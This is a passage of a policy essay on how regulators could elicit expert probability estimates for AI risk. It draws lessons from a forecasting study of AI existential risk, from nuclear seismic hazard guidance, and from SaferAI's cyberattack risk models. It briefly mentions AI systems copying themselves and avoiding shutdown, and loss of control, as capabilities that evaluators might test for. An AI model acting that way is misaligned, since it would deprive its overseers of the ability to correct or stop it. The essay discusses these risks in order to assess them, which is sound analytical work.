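In April and May 2023, the institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration, which kept the event and the format roughly the same for everyone and gave them time to talk. It recruited 22 people because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned domain experts whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. All of them estimated the chance that AI causes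 an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side.

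The gap in the adversarial collaboration is large partly because the organisers sought out people at the two ends of the range of opinion, so it doesn't measure how widely experts in general disagree. It does show that such a gap can persist despite a common definition and dozens of hours of work. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The organisers judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

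The remaining disagreement may not all be an honest difference about the facts. Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement in participants' views puzzling if they were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation on questions that nobody would score for decades. The people most worried about AI were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative things either group could learn was whether their own peers would change their minds. This would be expected if people partly take their views from their friends, but also if they sensibly defer to colleagues who know more.

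### How to average a sceptic and a pessimist

Someone who needs one number from the adversarial collaboration has to combine 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary mean is about 10%.

A popular alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and 0.12% becomes 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, about 0.0173. This converts back to a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or about 1.7%, roughly a sixth of the 10% that the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities gives.

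Using odds rather than probabilities in the geometric mean keeps the result from depending on whether the question is about catastrophe or survival. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 1.5%, which looks similar. But the same rule applied to the chances of *no* catastrophe, 80% and 99.88%, gives 89.4%, so the two results add up to only 91%. Even with odds, a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, compares several rules and leaves the zeros out of all of them. That is sensible, but it excludes the most sceptical people in the sample.

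Even the median can depend heavily on who is invited. If everyone in the collaboration had given exactly their group's median, the median of all 23 participants would be 20% with one more concerned participant and 0.12% with one more sceptic instead, a difference of a factor of about 170.

In this case it is probably best not to combine the groups, because any average mostly reflects how many people the organisers invited from each. Guidance could include this advice. If organisers do combine answers, the rule they set in advance should also cover answers of zero.

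### Is a hundredfold gap a useful result?

A critic could say the effort was for nothing, because the result would not help a minister decide how worried to be. The institute spent eight weeks and well over a thousand hours of people's time, used a careful definition and a structured discussion, and ended with two estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The participants did find out a good deal about where they disagree. Both groups expect powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics also think AI is risky in the long run. They put the chance of at least one of a group of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being, at 30%, against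 40% for the concerned group. Some of that convergence comes from the broader list of outcomes, but timing clearly matters a lot. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

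One question for the minister to investigate next is whether METR or a similar group will find, by 2030, that AI has developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. This was one of the best questions the participants could identify. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of this kind would change their views.

The reply is limited, though, because the institute expected the answer to that question to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. There may also be easier ways to identify what people disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a method for sorting arguments about AI from episodes of one podcast, and similarly concludes that the disagreements are mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. But such a method can't measure how large the disagreements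 are. Numerical estimates were needed to show that a gap of more than a hundredfold for this century shrinks to 40% against 30% over a longer period and a wider set of harms.

Whether the gap matters also depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 160 million lives in expectation if the risk is 20%, and almost a million if it is 0.12%. A government should pay for a cheap measure either way, and many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when they had to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes. But if the measure were a twenty-year halt to frontier development, which might mean forgoing a great deal of medicine and wealth, a minister could easily favour it if they believed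 the concerned group and refuse it if they believed the sceptics. The second premise holds for decisions that risk such large losses, and much less for cheap precautions.

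## What nuclear and environmental regulators wrote, and what it changed

The third premise is that, in other fields, written guidance has made estimates depend less on which experts are asked and how. Nuclear power offers the best test. US regulators sponsored guidance there in the 1990s, after two expert studies gave very different earthquake risks for the same plants. Later events give good reason to think that procedure matters, but weaker reason to think that writing it down helped.

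### Two answers for the same plants

Large earthquakes are too rare in the eastern United States for anyone to estimate their frequency near a given reactor by counting them. Seismologists instead judge where earthquakes can start, how often they happen, how large they get and how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance. A calculation turns these judgments into a hazard curve, which shows the yearly probability that shaking at the site will exceed any given level.

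In the 1980s two organisations did this for largely the same plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, covered most of them. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, though the medians were much closer. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, describes the original gap between the means as orders of magnitude. Both studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's figures were consistently higher.

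A gap of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a regulator requires the yearly chance of damaging shaking to be below 1 in 10,000. A plant passes if one study estimates the chance at 1 in 50,000, but the same plant fails if another study's estimate is ten times higher, at 1 in 5,000.

Both teams took uncertainty seriously and used well-qualified experts, but in different ways. Livermore questioned its experts one by one and kept contact between them to a minimum. EPRI gave everyone a common database, held workshops and put its earthquake-source experts into teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). To estimate the strength of shaking, Livermore asked a panel of experts, while EPRI relied on a few people at one consulting company,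 who chose and weighted three models.

### How far one expert moved the result

One of the five members of Livermore's shaking panel, known in the documents as expert 5, predicted much stronger shaking than the other four. The Department of Energy (1992) was then writing a standard for earthquake hazard at its own sites, and it printed a complaint from a reviewer who wanted expert 5 left out. The reviewer calculated that including this expert raised the standard's estimate of peak ground acceleration by about 25 to 40%.

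The department had excluded expert 5 from an earlier draft. It put the expert back in partly because a figure on the high side would keep engineering assessments stable until the dispute was finally resolved, which was still 1.5 to 2 years away. So the department was deciding who counted as an expert partly by how the resulting figure would affect those assessments. The reviewer replied that engineers already add a little caution at every step, and that these additions can double or triple the final demands on a building.

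Risk Engineering's *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky* (1991) allows a closer look. Paducah was a uranium enrichment plant rather than a reactor, near the faults behind the great New Madrid earthquakes of 1811 and 1812. The consultancy ran the numbers with and without expert 5. These are the accelerations on rock, as a fraction of gravity (g), that the median estimate gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded in a year:

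| Analysis | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|
| EPRI | 0.21 g |
| Livermore, without expert 5 | 0.25 g |
| Livermore, with expert 5 | 0.31 g |
| EPRI and Livermore combined, without expert 5 | 0.22 g |
| EPRI and Livermore combined, with expert 5 | 0.22 g |
| New analysis that allows for long ruptures | 0.31 g |

One of the five experts, expert 5, raised Livermore's figure by about a quarter. For slower shaking, at one cycle per second, Livermore's figure with expert 5 included was more than three times EPRI's. Expert 5 made almost no difference to the combined median for peak acceleration.

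The last row of the table is the most instructive because it shows the effect of an assumption that both studies shared. Both had treated every earthquake as a single point, although a large earthquake near Paducah could break a long stretch of fault. When Risk Engineering allowed for this, the estimate rose to 0.31 g, and the consultancy adopted that analysis as its definitive result. At this site, the shared assumption seems to have mattered at least as much as the expert people were arguing about, and it would have mattered even if the two studies had agreed perfectly.

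These figures are all medians, and the dispute was worst over means. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, roughly 20 times higher, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. Budnitz and colleagues point out that an average like this can be a number that nobody on the panel, including the outlier, thinks represents the field.

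### What caused the gap

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its seven members, led by Robert Budnitz, set out to reconcile the two studies and ended up writing guidance for future ones.

In the abstract of its report, the committee states as its most important conclusion that differences in results "are due to procedural rather than technical differences". This would be very good evidence for the third premise, but the committee is more cautious in the rest of the report. In the executive summary, it says only that many of the major potential pitfalls are procedural. In the introduction, it mentions a "strong feeling" among practitioners that procedure was an important reason for the gap between the two studies, and admits that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation. The committee also chose not to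 examine the studies forensically, so the conclusion in the abstract is an experienced group's judgment, which the group did not try to prove.

Livermore's own investigations provided better evidence. According to the National Research Council panel, the first, in 1987, found that the two teams' results differed because they had counted earthquakes from different minimum sizes, used different models of shaking, and differed on whether to correct for local ground conditions. This did not explain why competent people had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the gap to the way organisers had elicited those inputs. Once the researchers took this into account, the difference in the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

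The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 guidelines identify one of these faults, and simple algebra shows how large an error it could cause. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur in a region with the formula log₁₀ N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater. The overall rate depends on *a*, and *b* determines how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases.

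Suppose the records show about one earthquake a year of magnitude 3 or more. An expert might accept either *a* = 2.4 with *b* = 0.8 or *a* = 3.6 with *b* = 1.2, since both fit that record. The first pair implies an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more about every 250 years, and the second about every 4,000 years. But if an analyst treats the two values as independent, the calculation will also pair *a* = 3.6 with *b* = 0.8. This implies an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more about every 16 years and about 16 a year of magnitude 3 or more, when the records show only about one. The result goes into the average even though no expert believes it. Plotting the curve and showing it to the expert would expose the mistake, and Budnitz and colleagues recommend doing so before anyone's answers become final.

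This story supports the view that careless elicitation can produce large and spurious disagreements. It is less helpful to the claim that *written guidance* cures them, because Livermore found the cause while the committee was still assembling. Good analysts who went back to their experts had closed most of the gap before there was any guidance to follow. (They didn't close all of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that Livermore's means stayed higher after a follow-up study in 1993, particularly for shaking with a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually matters most for reactor safety.)

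### Proponents, evaluators and four levels of effort

The committee's most influential idea was to separate the jobs that experts do. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis, as scientists normally do. An evaluator considers every serious hypothesis, questions the proponents and decides how much weight each view deserves. A resource expert explains a particular set of data or a method. One person can do more than one of these jobs, as long as everyone knows which one they are doing at the time. The same separation in AI risk assessment would let a developer's staff argue their case without also setting the risk estimate.

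In the most elaborate studies, evaluators first give their own assessment, then estimate the spread of views that the whole community of informed specialists would hold if it had seen the same evidence. The second estimate is the main aim of the study. It requires evaluators to agree only on how divided the field is, not on the science, and the committee found this much easier to obtain. In its trial workshops, experts disagreed about which model of ground shaking they would use if they could have only one, but the weights they assigned across all the models were very similar.

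The committee also defined four levels of study, so that people with small problems wouldn't have to pay for large panels. It illustrated them with a bridge in southeastern Illinois and a geologist who believes that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years:

1. At Level 1, an analyst reads the published work, including the geologist's, and estimates the range of informed opinion alone.
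2. At Level 2, the analyst also contacts the geologist and other specialists, and asks how anyone knows that the ancient earthquakes were large or when they happened.
3. At Level 3, the analyst brings these people together to argue in person, then makes the assessment.
4. At Level 4, a panel of evaluators hears the argument and gives its own judgments, which a facilitator draws together.

The choice of level depends on how controversial the issue is, how much it affects the result, how much money is available, and how concerned the public is. Budnitz and colleagues thought most issues would never need a panel. For the most important facilities, they expected sponsors to spend more than a million dollars on the study and the science behind it.

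They also had a clever but incomplete answer to expert 5. If one member of a panel of five holds a view that nobody else in the field shares, that view gets a weight of one fifth. If the organisers added four more experts, the new members would resemble the other four, and the outlier's weight would fall to one ninth, which is closer to that view's true share of the field.

In the example with four answers of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 1,000, reweighting only lowers the mean from about 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 8,300, which is still twelve times the other four experts' estimate. It also assumes that the organisers know how rare the outlier's view is. The committee relied more on choosing panel members who were willing to act as evaluators, making them explain their reasoning to each other, and agreeing in advance on the grounds for removing someone. It expected equal weights to be fine in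 most cases after these steps.

This gives the facilitator a lot of power. The committee's safeguard was a peer review panel that follows the study from the start, because procedural mistakes are hard to spot in a finished report.

### The National Research Council's reservations

At the NRC's request, the National Research Council panel reviewed the committee's work while it was in progress, and the panel worried that this would compromise its independence. It met with the committee three times and sent a formal letter in March 1995 with its concerns about an incomplete draft.

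The panel's published review is broadly favourable, with reservations about scope. The committee had written mainly with nuclear plants in mind, where owners will pay almost anything to prevent a catastrophic failure, and this shaped its recommendations. The panel expected the full procedure to be so costly that almost nobody would use it except for major critical facilities. It also noted that the committee had never asked whether a probabilistic analysis was the right tool. The sponsors had told the committee not to discuss the older alternative, which is to design for the worst plausible earthquake, and the panel accepted this as a limit of the assignment.

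Its most general warning, which applies at least as much to AI, was that even the most careful statistical analysis cannot fully make up for incomplete data and defective scientific knowledge.

### From a committee's report to a route through licensing

The 1997 guidance was abstract, and the committee said nobody had yet carried out its most elaborate procedure in full. Practical experience came from individual projects, the best known of which concerned Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. An earthquake study there began while the committee was still deliberating and drew on its drafts. It used 18 experts in six teams to describe the sources of earthquakes and another seven experts to estimate how strongly the ground would shake. The organisers handed out hats labelled "evaluator" and "proponent" to remind people which role they were in.

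The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that ten experts took about two and a half years to assess the volcanic hazard at the same site. Five later studies there, on matters such as corrosion and groundwater, took about one year each. The organisers kept these studies short by using only four or five experts per panel, holding workshops close together, narrowing the questions and making experts commit to a schedule by contract.

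The hardest test came in Switzerland, where a study called PEGASOS applied Level 4 to the country's four nuclear sites, its first use outside the United States. The Swiss regulator approved the method beforehand and accepted the results. But the mean hazard was higher than in studies from some 15 years earlier, and the plants' owners, who had not followed the work closely, objected. A critic on their side argued in 2005 that the method kept adding uncertainties without limit. The study's managers traced most of the difference to the older calculations, which had mishandled random variation in shaking and contained a plain error. Other seismologists rejected the criticism, and the owners later paid for a refinement of the study that used the same method.

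One of the PEGASOS panels had to estimate how the ground under each plant would respond, with little information about what it was made of. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the money would have been better spent collecting data at the sites, and that expert judgment should not replace data that one can reasonably obtain. Morgan gives much the same warning.

The 2012 guidelines turned these experiences into practical advice, mostly for Level 3. They say that following them does not guarantee a plant owner the regulator's acceptance, but it should shorten the review and make approval more likely.

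After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC required American plant owners to reassess their earthquake hazard. Owners in the central and eastern states could start from a regional model of earthquake sources that a Level 3 study had produced, and the NRC directed those in the west to carry out their own Level 3 studies. The guidance was still not law, but in practice the procedure had become part of satisfying the regulator.

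The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) added advice on Level 1 and 2 studies, which earlier documents had neglected, and on deciding when an old study needs replacing. It describes a framework the regulator will accept for earthquake studies at nuclear sites, and draws on projects in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

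The most recent step extended the practice beyond earthquakes. NRC staff had been using the earthquake documents for other problems and had to reinterpret them each time. In November 2024 the NRC published the general guidance cited earlier on questions, panels and training, which covers any decision that its staff base partly on risk. The staff tested a draft on three real problems and settled on a ten-step process. The guidance supplements the older documents rather than replacing them. It lists advice on how to weight different experts as unfinished work, so the problem of expert 5 was still partly open 27 years after the committee reported.

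### Deaths from fine particles

The US Environmental Protection Agency worked in the opposite order, running a large elicitation first and writing about how to do elicitation five years later.

Most of the benefits that the US Environmental Protection Agency calculates for its clean-air rules come from preventing deaths from fine particles, so its estimates depend heavily on how deadly it thinks the particles are. In 2006 it reported 12 experts' estimates of how much the death rate among American adults would fall if long-term exposure fell by one microgram per cubic metre of air. Ten of the experts thought it at least 90% likely that fine particles cause early deaths, and the other two put the probability at 70% and 35%.

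The agency kept the experts' answers separate and ran its economic analysis of a stricter daily limit once for each expert. Estimated benefits for the year 2020 ranged from roughly $9 billion to $76 billion, depending on whose answer it used. Even the lowest estimate exceeded the cost of a little over $5 billion, so the disagreement didn't affect whether the rule was worth having. It couldn't have changed the limit either, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when it sets these standards.

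In later analyses, the agency took its main estimates from long-running studies of the health of large populations, and used the experts' answers mainly to show how uncertain those estimates were. It seems reasonable to use expert judgment only to supplement the evidence when researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people for years.

The study came out in 2006, so its quality can't be credited to the agency's 2011 white paper, which had no official force. The study is mild evidence against the need for guidance, since the agency carried out a careful elicitation without any guidance of its own.

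The nuclear guidance became part of regulatory practice and has been revised several times and used in at least six countries, while the environmental white paper remained advice. (The European Food Safety Authority also set out methods for its own field in its 2014 guidance.) The difference seems to come from the incentives to follow each text rather than from their quality. A plant owner who follows the SSHAC process can expect an easier review from the authority that controls the owner's licence, whereas an official who followed the white paper could expect little beyond a better study.

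### More accurate, or easier to defend?

Nobody knows whether the nuclear guidance made estimates of earthquake hazard more accurate, and nobody is likely to find out soon, because strong shaking is rare. If each of the 56 sites covered by both the Livermore and EPRI studies had a true chance of 1 in 10,000 per year of shaking above some level, we would expect about 0.17 such events across all the sites in 30 years, or about 1.7 if the true chance were ten times higher.

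If the sites are independent, the chance of seeing no events is about 85% in the first case and 19% in the second. Thirty years without an event would favour the lower estimate by only a factor of four or five, and exactly one event would favour the higher estimate by a factor of about two. A regulator would therefore have to wait generations to tell apart two estimates that differ tenfold.

The committee set a more modest test: it would judge its guidance a success if different groups, working independently, got results that overlapped within their broad bands of uncertainty. This is a sensible aim, but wider bands make it easier to meet. Two studies that each give a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 will overlap even if they have other flaws.

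The obvious way to test the guidance would be to have two teams follow it separately at the same plants. Livermore and EPRI studied the same plants separately, but without the guidance. The industry has had good reasons to share one regional model instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that pooling resources this way saves owners time, makes better use of scarce experts, and produces results that are more consistent and less open to challenge. But two sites that share a model will agree for that reason alone, so their agreement is no more reassuring than agreement between two studies that both treat earthquakes as points.

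The lessons in each new edition come mainly from projects that used the method. The 2018 guidelines, for example, rest on a review of projects that had applied it successfully. Such reviews are a good way to improve the procedure, but without a comparison group they give little evidence of whether it beats the alternatives. These projects also had rich sponsors and some of the best facilitators in the field, so money and patience, rather than the method, may explain their success.

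There is better evidence that guidance made estimates easier to compare and check. After Livermore and EPRI published, specialists argued for years about why the results differed. PEGASOS led to another angry dispute, but its extensive documentation gave each side specific points to argue about, and the managers traced most of the difference between its results and the older ones to particular faults in the older work. Guidance also gave regulators a standard for judging a study before they saw its results. The Department of Energy had no such standard in 1992, when it was deciding whether to keep expert 5.

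The third premise holds in a limited form. Guidance now tells people to look for the particular faults that inflated the Livermore figures, and this has probably done some good. But advocates of guidance on AI should not cite the nuclear record to promise more accurate probabilities. They can fairly promise estimates that outsiders can compare and examine in detail. That would be useful to an AI Office holding dozens of forecasts in dozens of formats, even if no single forecast improved.

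### What the earthquake specialists had to work with

Even this limited success may not transfer to frontier AI. Seismologists had several advantages, including that faults don't change their behaviour when someone publishes a forecast or builds a better computer, so the committee could aim for results that would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information turned up. That made a study of two and a half years reasonable, but one that long would make much less sense if the AI systems being assessed were out of date before the experts finished.

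Earthquake experts also had measurements to draw on, which at Yucca Mountain came from some 15 years of work at the site, including more than 50 trenches that geologists had dug across faults to look for old earthquakes. Even experts who disagreed bitterly about the strength of shaking accepted the same formula for turning their answers into a yearly probability, so an organiser could find out which input caused a disagreement. No such formula is accepted for the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe.

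However, Budnitz and colleagues wrote that in regions such as the eastern seaboard, scientists didn't properly understand even the sources or mechanisms of earthquakes. Regulators used expert judgment there for that reason, and the procedure still helped to expose errors such as the impossible pairs of *a* and *b*. The nuclear case suggests that poor understanding of AI isn't by itself a reason to skip an elicitation, though it is a reason to expect wide ranges from one.

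Of the advantages nuclear regulation had, AI most clearly lacks a licensing authority. Reactor owners accepted the workshops, reviewers and cost because the NRC could refuse to let them build or run a reactor. An AI developer that ignored elicitation guidance today would lose little under the California and New York laws, and would risk trouble with regulators in Europe only if the AI Office decided such guidance was part of the state of the art.

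## What experts should be asked for

Guidance must specify what to ask experts before it covers panels or workshops. Experts could estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. They could instead estimate component quantities, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, which an analyst would then multiply together. Or they could answer a different kind of question, such as how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is.

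### The probability of the catastrophe

Asking directly gives the regulator the answer it needs. With the probability that a model's release leads to an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, the regulator can weigh the expected deaths against the benefits of release or the cost of another safeguard. It can also compare that probability with the risks other industries tolerate. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one catastrophe in about 114,000 aircraft-years.

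A direct question also lets experts allow for risks they can't list. An expert who suspects there are routes to disaster nobody has thought of can add a percentage point to their estimate.

An expert asked for the overall risk of an AI-assisted biological attack has to estimate several things at once: how many people want to carry out an attack, how many would get past the model's safeguards, how much the model would help them, and how often the police would stop them. A virologist may know a great deal about the laboratory work and almost nothing about terrorists. A single number also doesn't show which of these estimates the experts disagree about.

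### Breaking the question into steps

Nuclear engineers dealt with a similar problem by splitting accidents into smaller events. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave each event in a reactor disaster a probability and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of this approach on a complex engineered system. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has adapted the approach to AI. Murray and colleagues describe its six-step method, which SaferAI has tested mainly on cyberattacks.

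The analysts start by choosing scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, such as a criminal group that uses ransomware against small companies. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that seem realistic, have been common in the past and could be affected by AI.

Next they split each scenario into risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is the most complicated, so they divide it further into the stages of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving around inside it.

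The third step is to set a baseline, the value each factor would have if attackers got no real help from AI. The analysts take it from historical data where they can, and a specialist checks the figures. To test this check, SaferAI once secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three.

The analysts then use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to gauge how capable a model is. They looked at about two dozen and chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

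In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift, which is how much AI increases the number of attackers, their success or the damage they cause. The analysts show the experts a benchmark task and ask what value one of these factors would have if that were the hardest task the attackers' model could reliably solve. The experts use the IDEA protocol to answer this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. In principle, the analysts don't need to convene a new panel when a new model comes out, because they can use its benchmark score to find the risk from the existing estimates.

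Finally, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of yearly damage.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50%, the damage rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. An expert who estimated the total directly could easily miss that four modest increases multiply it by five.

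Using only one expert's estimates in each run prevents the computer from pairing one person's high estimate of the number of attackers with someone else's high success rate. But the computer still draws each of that expert's factors separately. Livermore's analysts inflated their earthquake figures by treating linked values as independent, and the same could happen here.

### A pilot with one question

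Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested the elicitation on one stage of an attack. In the scenario, criminals have used a targeted email to trick their way into a large American company and must now create malware and run it on the company's systems. The organisers told participants that the chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

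The organisers invited 20 people to a two-hour online workshop and 11 accepted. Only seven answered every question, and the organisers then discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. For each of five Cybench tasks, participants had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer alone, five minutes to discuss and two and a half to revise.

The pooled estimates put the criminals' chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. The second range is so wide mostly because the organisers split the participants into two discussion groups that disagreed. One group thought such a model would help criminals a lot, because many of them have limited skills. The other thought it would help only a little, because real attacks are messier than Cybench tasks.

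The individual answers published by Murray and colleagues suggest that discussion widened this gap. On the fourth task, which took the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of the first group averaged 52% before discussion and 58% after. The two remaining members of the other group went from about 34% to 33%. With five people, this could easily be chance. But if organisers have to split a panel, it seems wise to reunite it before the final answers, and guidance could ask for that.

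Even this narrow question turned out to be ambiguous. Participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. A clairvoyant would have asked the same things. The 25% may also have acted as an anchor, since every final answer on the easiest task was between 25.5% and 30%. (They may simply have been right that a model which can only do easy tasks adds little.)

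### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI then built complete models of nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. SaferAI gave the experts far more time than in the pilot, but this made the work expensive. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario had ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to give up to 50 estimates per round, each with a range and a reason. SaferAI says this took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, it used language models in place of the experts.

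The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities can't exceed 100% and quantities have no such limit. Oddly, one expert gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task from the easiest to the hardest.

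In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, it apparently lowered the damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the language models predicted that current AI tools would hinder these attackers, and partly because the models' ranges were too narrow. The researchers calculate the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, so it depends on the range as well as the best guess. If a ransom is most likely to be $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $10.8 million, the mean is $2.5 million. If the range shrinks to $0.5–1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million. An organiser who asks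 only for best guesses, or who doesn't question narrow ranges, can therefore badly underestimate the damage.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. The regulator also can't use these numbers to answer its question, because they are average yearly losses in dollars. An average of $1 billion a year could mean that criminals steal about $1 billion every year, or that each year has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The regulator is mostly worried about the second case. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges capture uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of possible outcomes. The ranges therefore probably underestimate extreme losses, which the researchers would model separately.

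They expect the method to extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control looks like the hardest of these, because AI systems can't escape human control in a world without AI, so there is no pre-AI baseline.

### How errors build up

If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 0.5 chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If an expert says 0.6 for each stage instead, the estimate rises to 7.8%, about two and a half times as high. With ten stages, the same difference would multiply the estimate by about six.

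Errors in different directions mostly cancel out. For example, estimates of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 multiply to 2.9%, close to the 3.1% that five estimates of 0.5 would give. The greater concern is a bias that pushes every estimate the same way, since five estimates of 0.6 would give 7.8%. Some participants in the pilot noticed such a bias, because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty and felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Still, an error of two and a half times is small next to the gaps of a hundred times or more that direct questions about AI catastrophe produce.

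Links between the stages can cause larger errors. Suppose half of all companies have weak security, which gives an attacker a 90% chance of success at each of five stages, and the other half have strong security, which gives a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 3.1% again. But about 59% of attacks on the weak companies succeed and almost none on the strong ones do, so the true success rate is about 30%, nearly ten times the estimate, even though the average for each stage was correct.

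The solution is to ask for the chance of each stage *given* that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. An attacker who gets through the first stage is probably inside a weak company, so the right figure for the second stage is 82%. SaferAI words its questions this way, although experts may struggle to keep the condition in mind through dozens of estimates. SaferAI leaves out other links, such as the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it becomes easier. Jackson and colleagues explain that analysts rarely include every link because ten factors form 45 pairs, and someone would have to estimate how strongly each pair is linked.

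Risk models also leave out some scenarios. Analysts can allow for unmodelled routes to success by adding what they call a leak term, but SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity. For reasons like this, experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues suspected that many current risk models give only a lower bound on the risk. Murray co-wrote the paper describing the workshop, so the criticism comes partly from the people who developed the method.

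A lower bound can still help someone decide which defence to pay for. Two analysts may disagree about the total damage but agree that better email filters would prevent more of it than better backups would. But a lower bound of 1% is not much use to a regulator who needs to know whether the risk exceeds a limit of 5%.

These totals may not be lower bounds, either. SaferAI assumes that attackers can get past all of a model's safeguards and that companies don't improve their defences as AI improves. Both assumptions raise the estimate, and they could raise it by more than the missing scenarios lower it. It is safest to conclude that the total is wrong by an unknown amount in an unknown direction, and that guidance should require analysts to list which assumptions raise it and which lower it.

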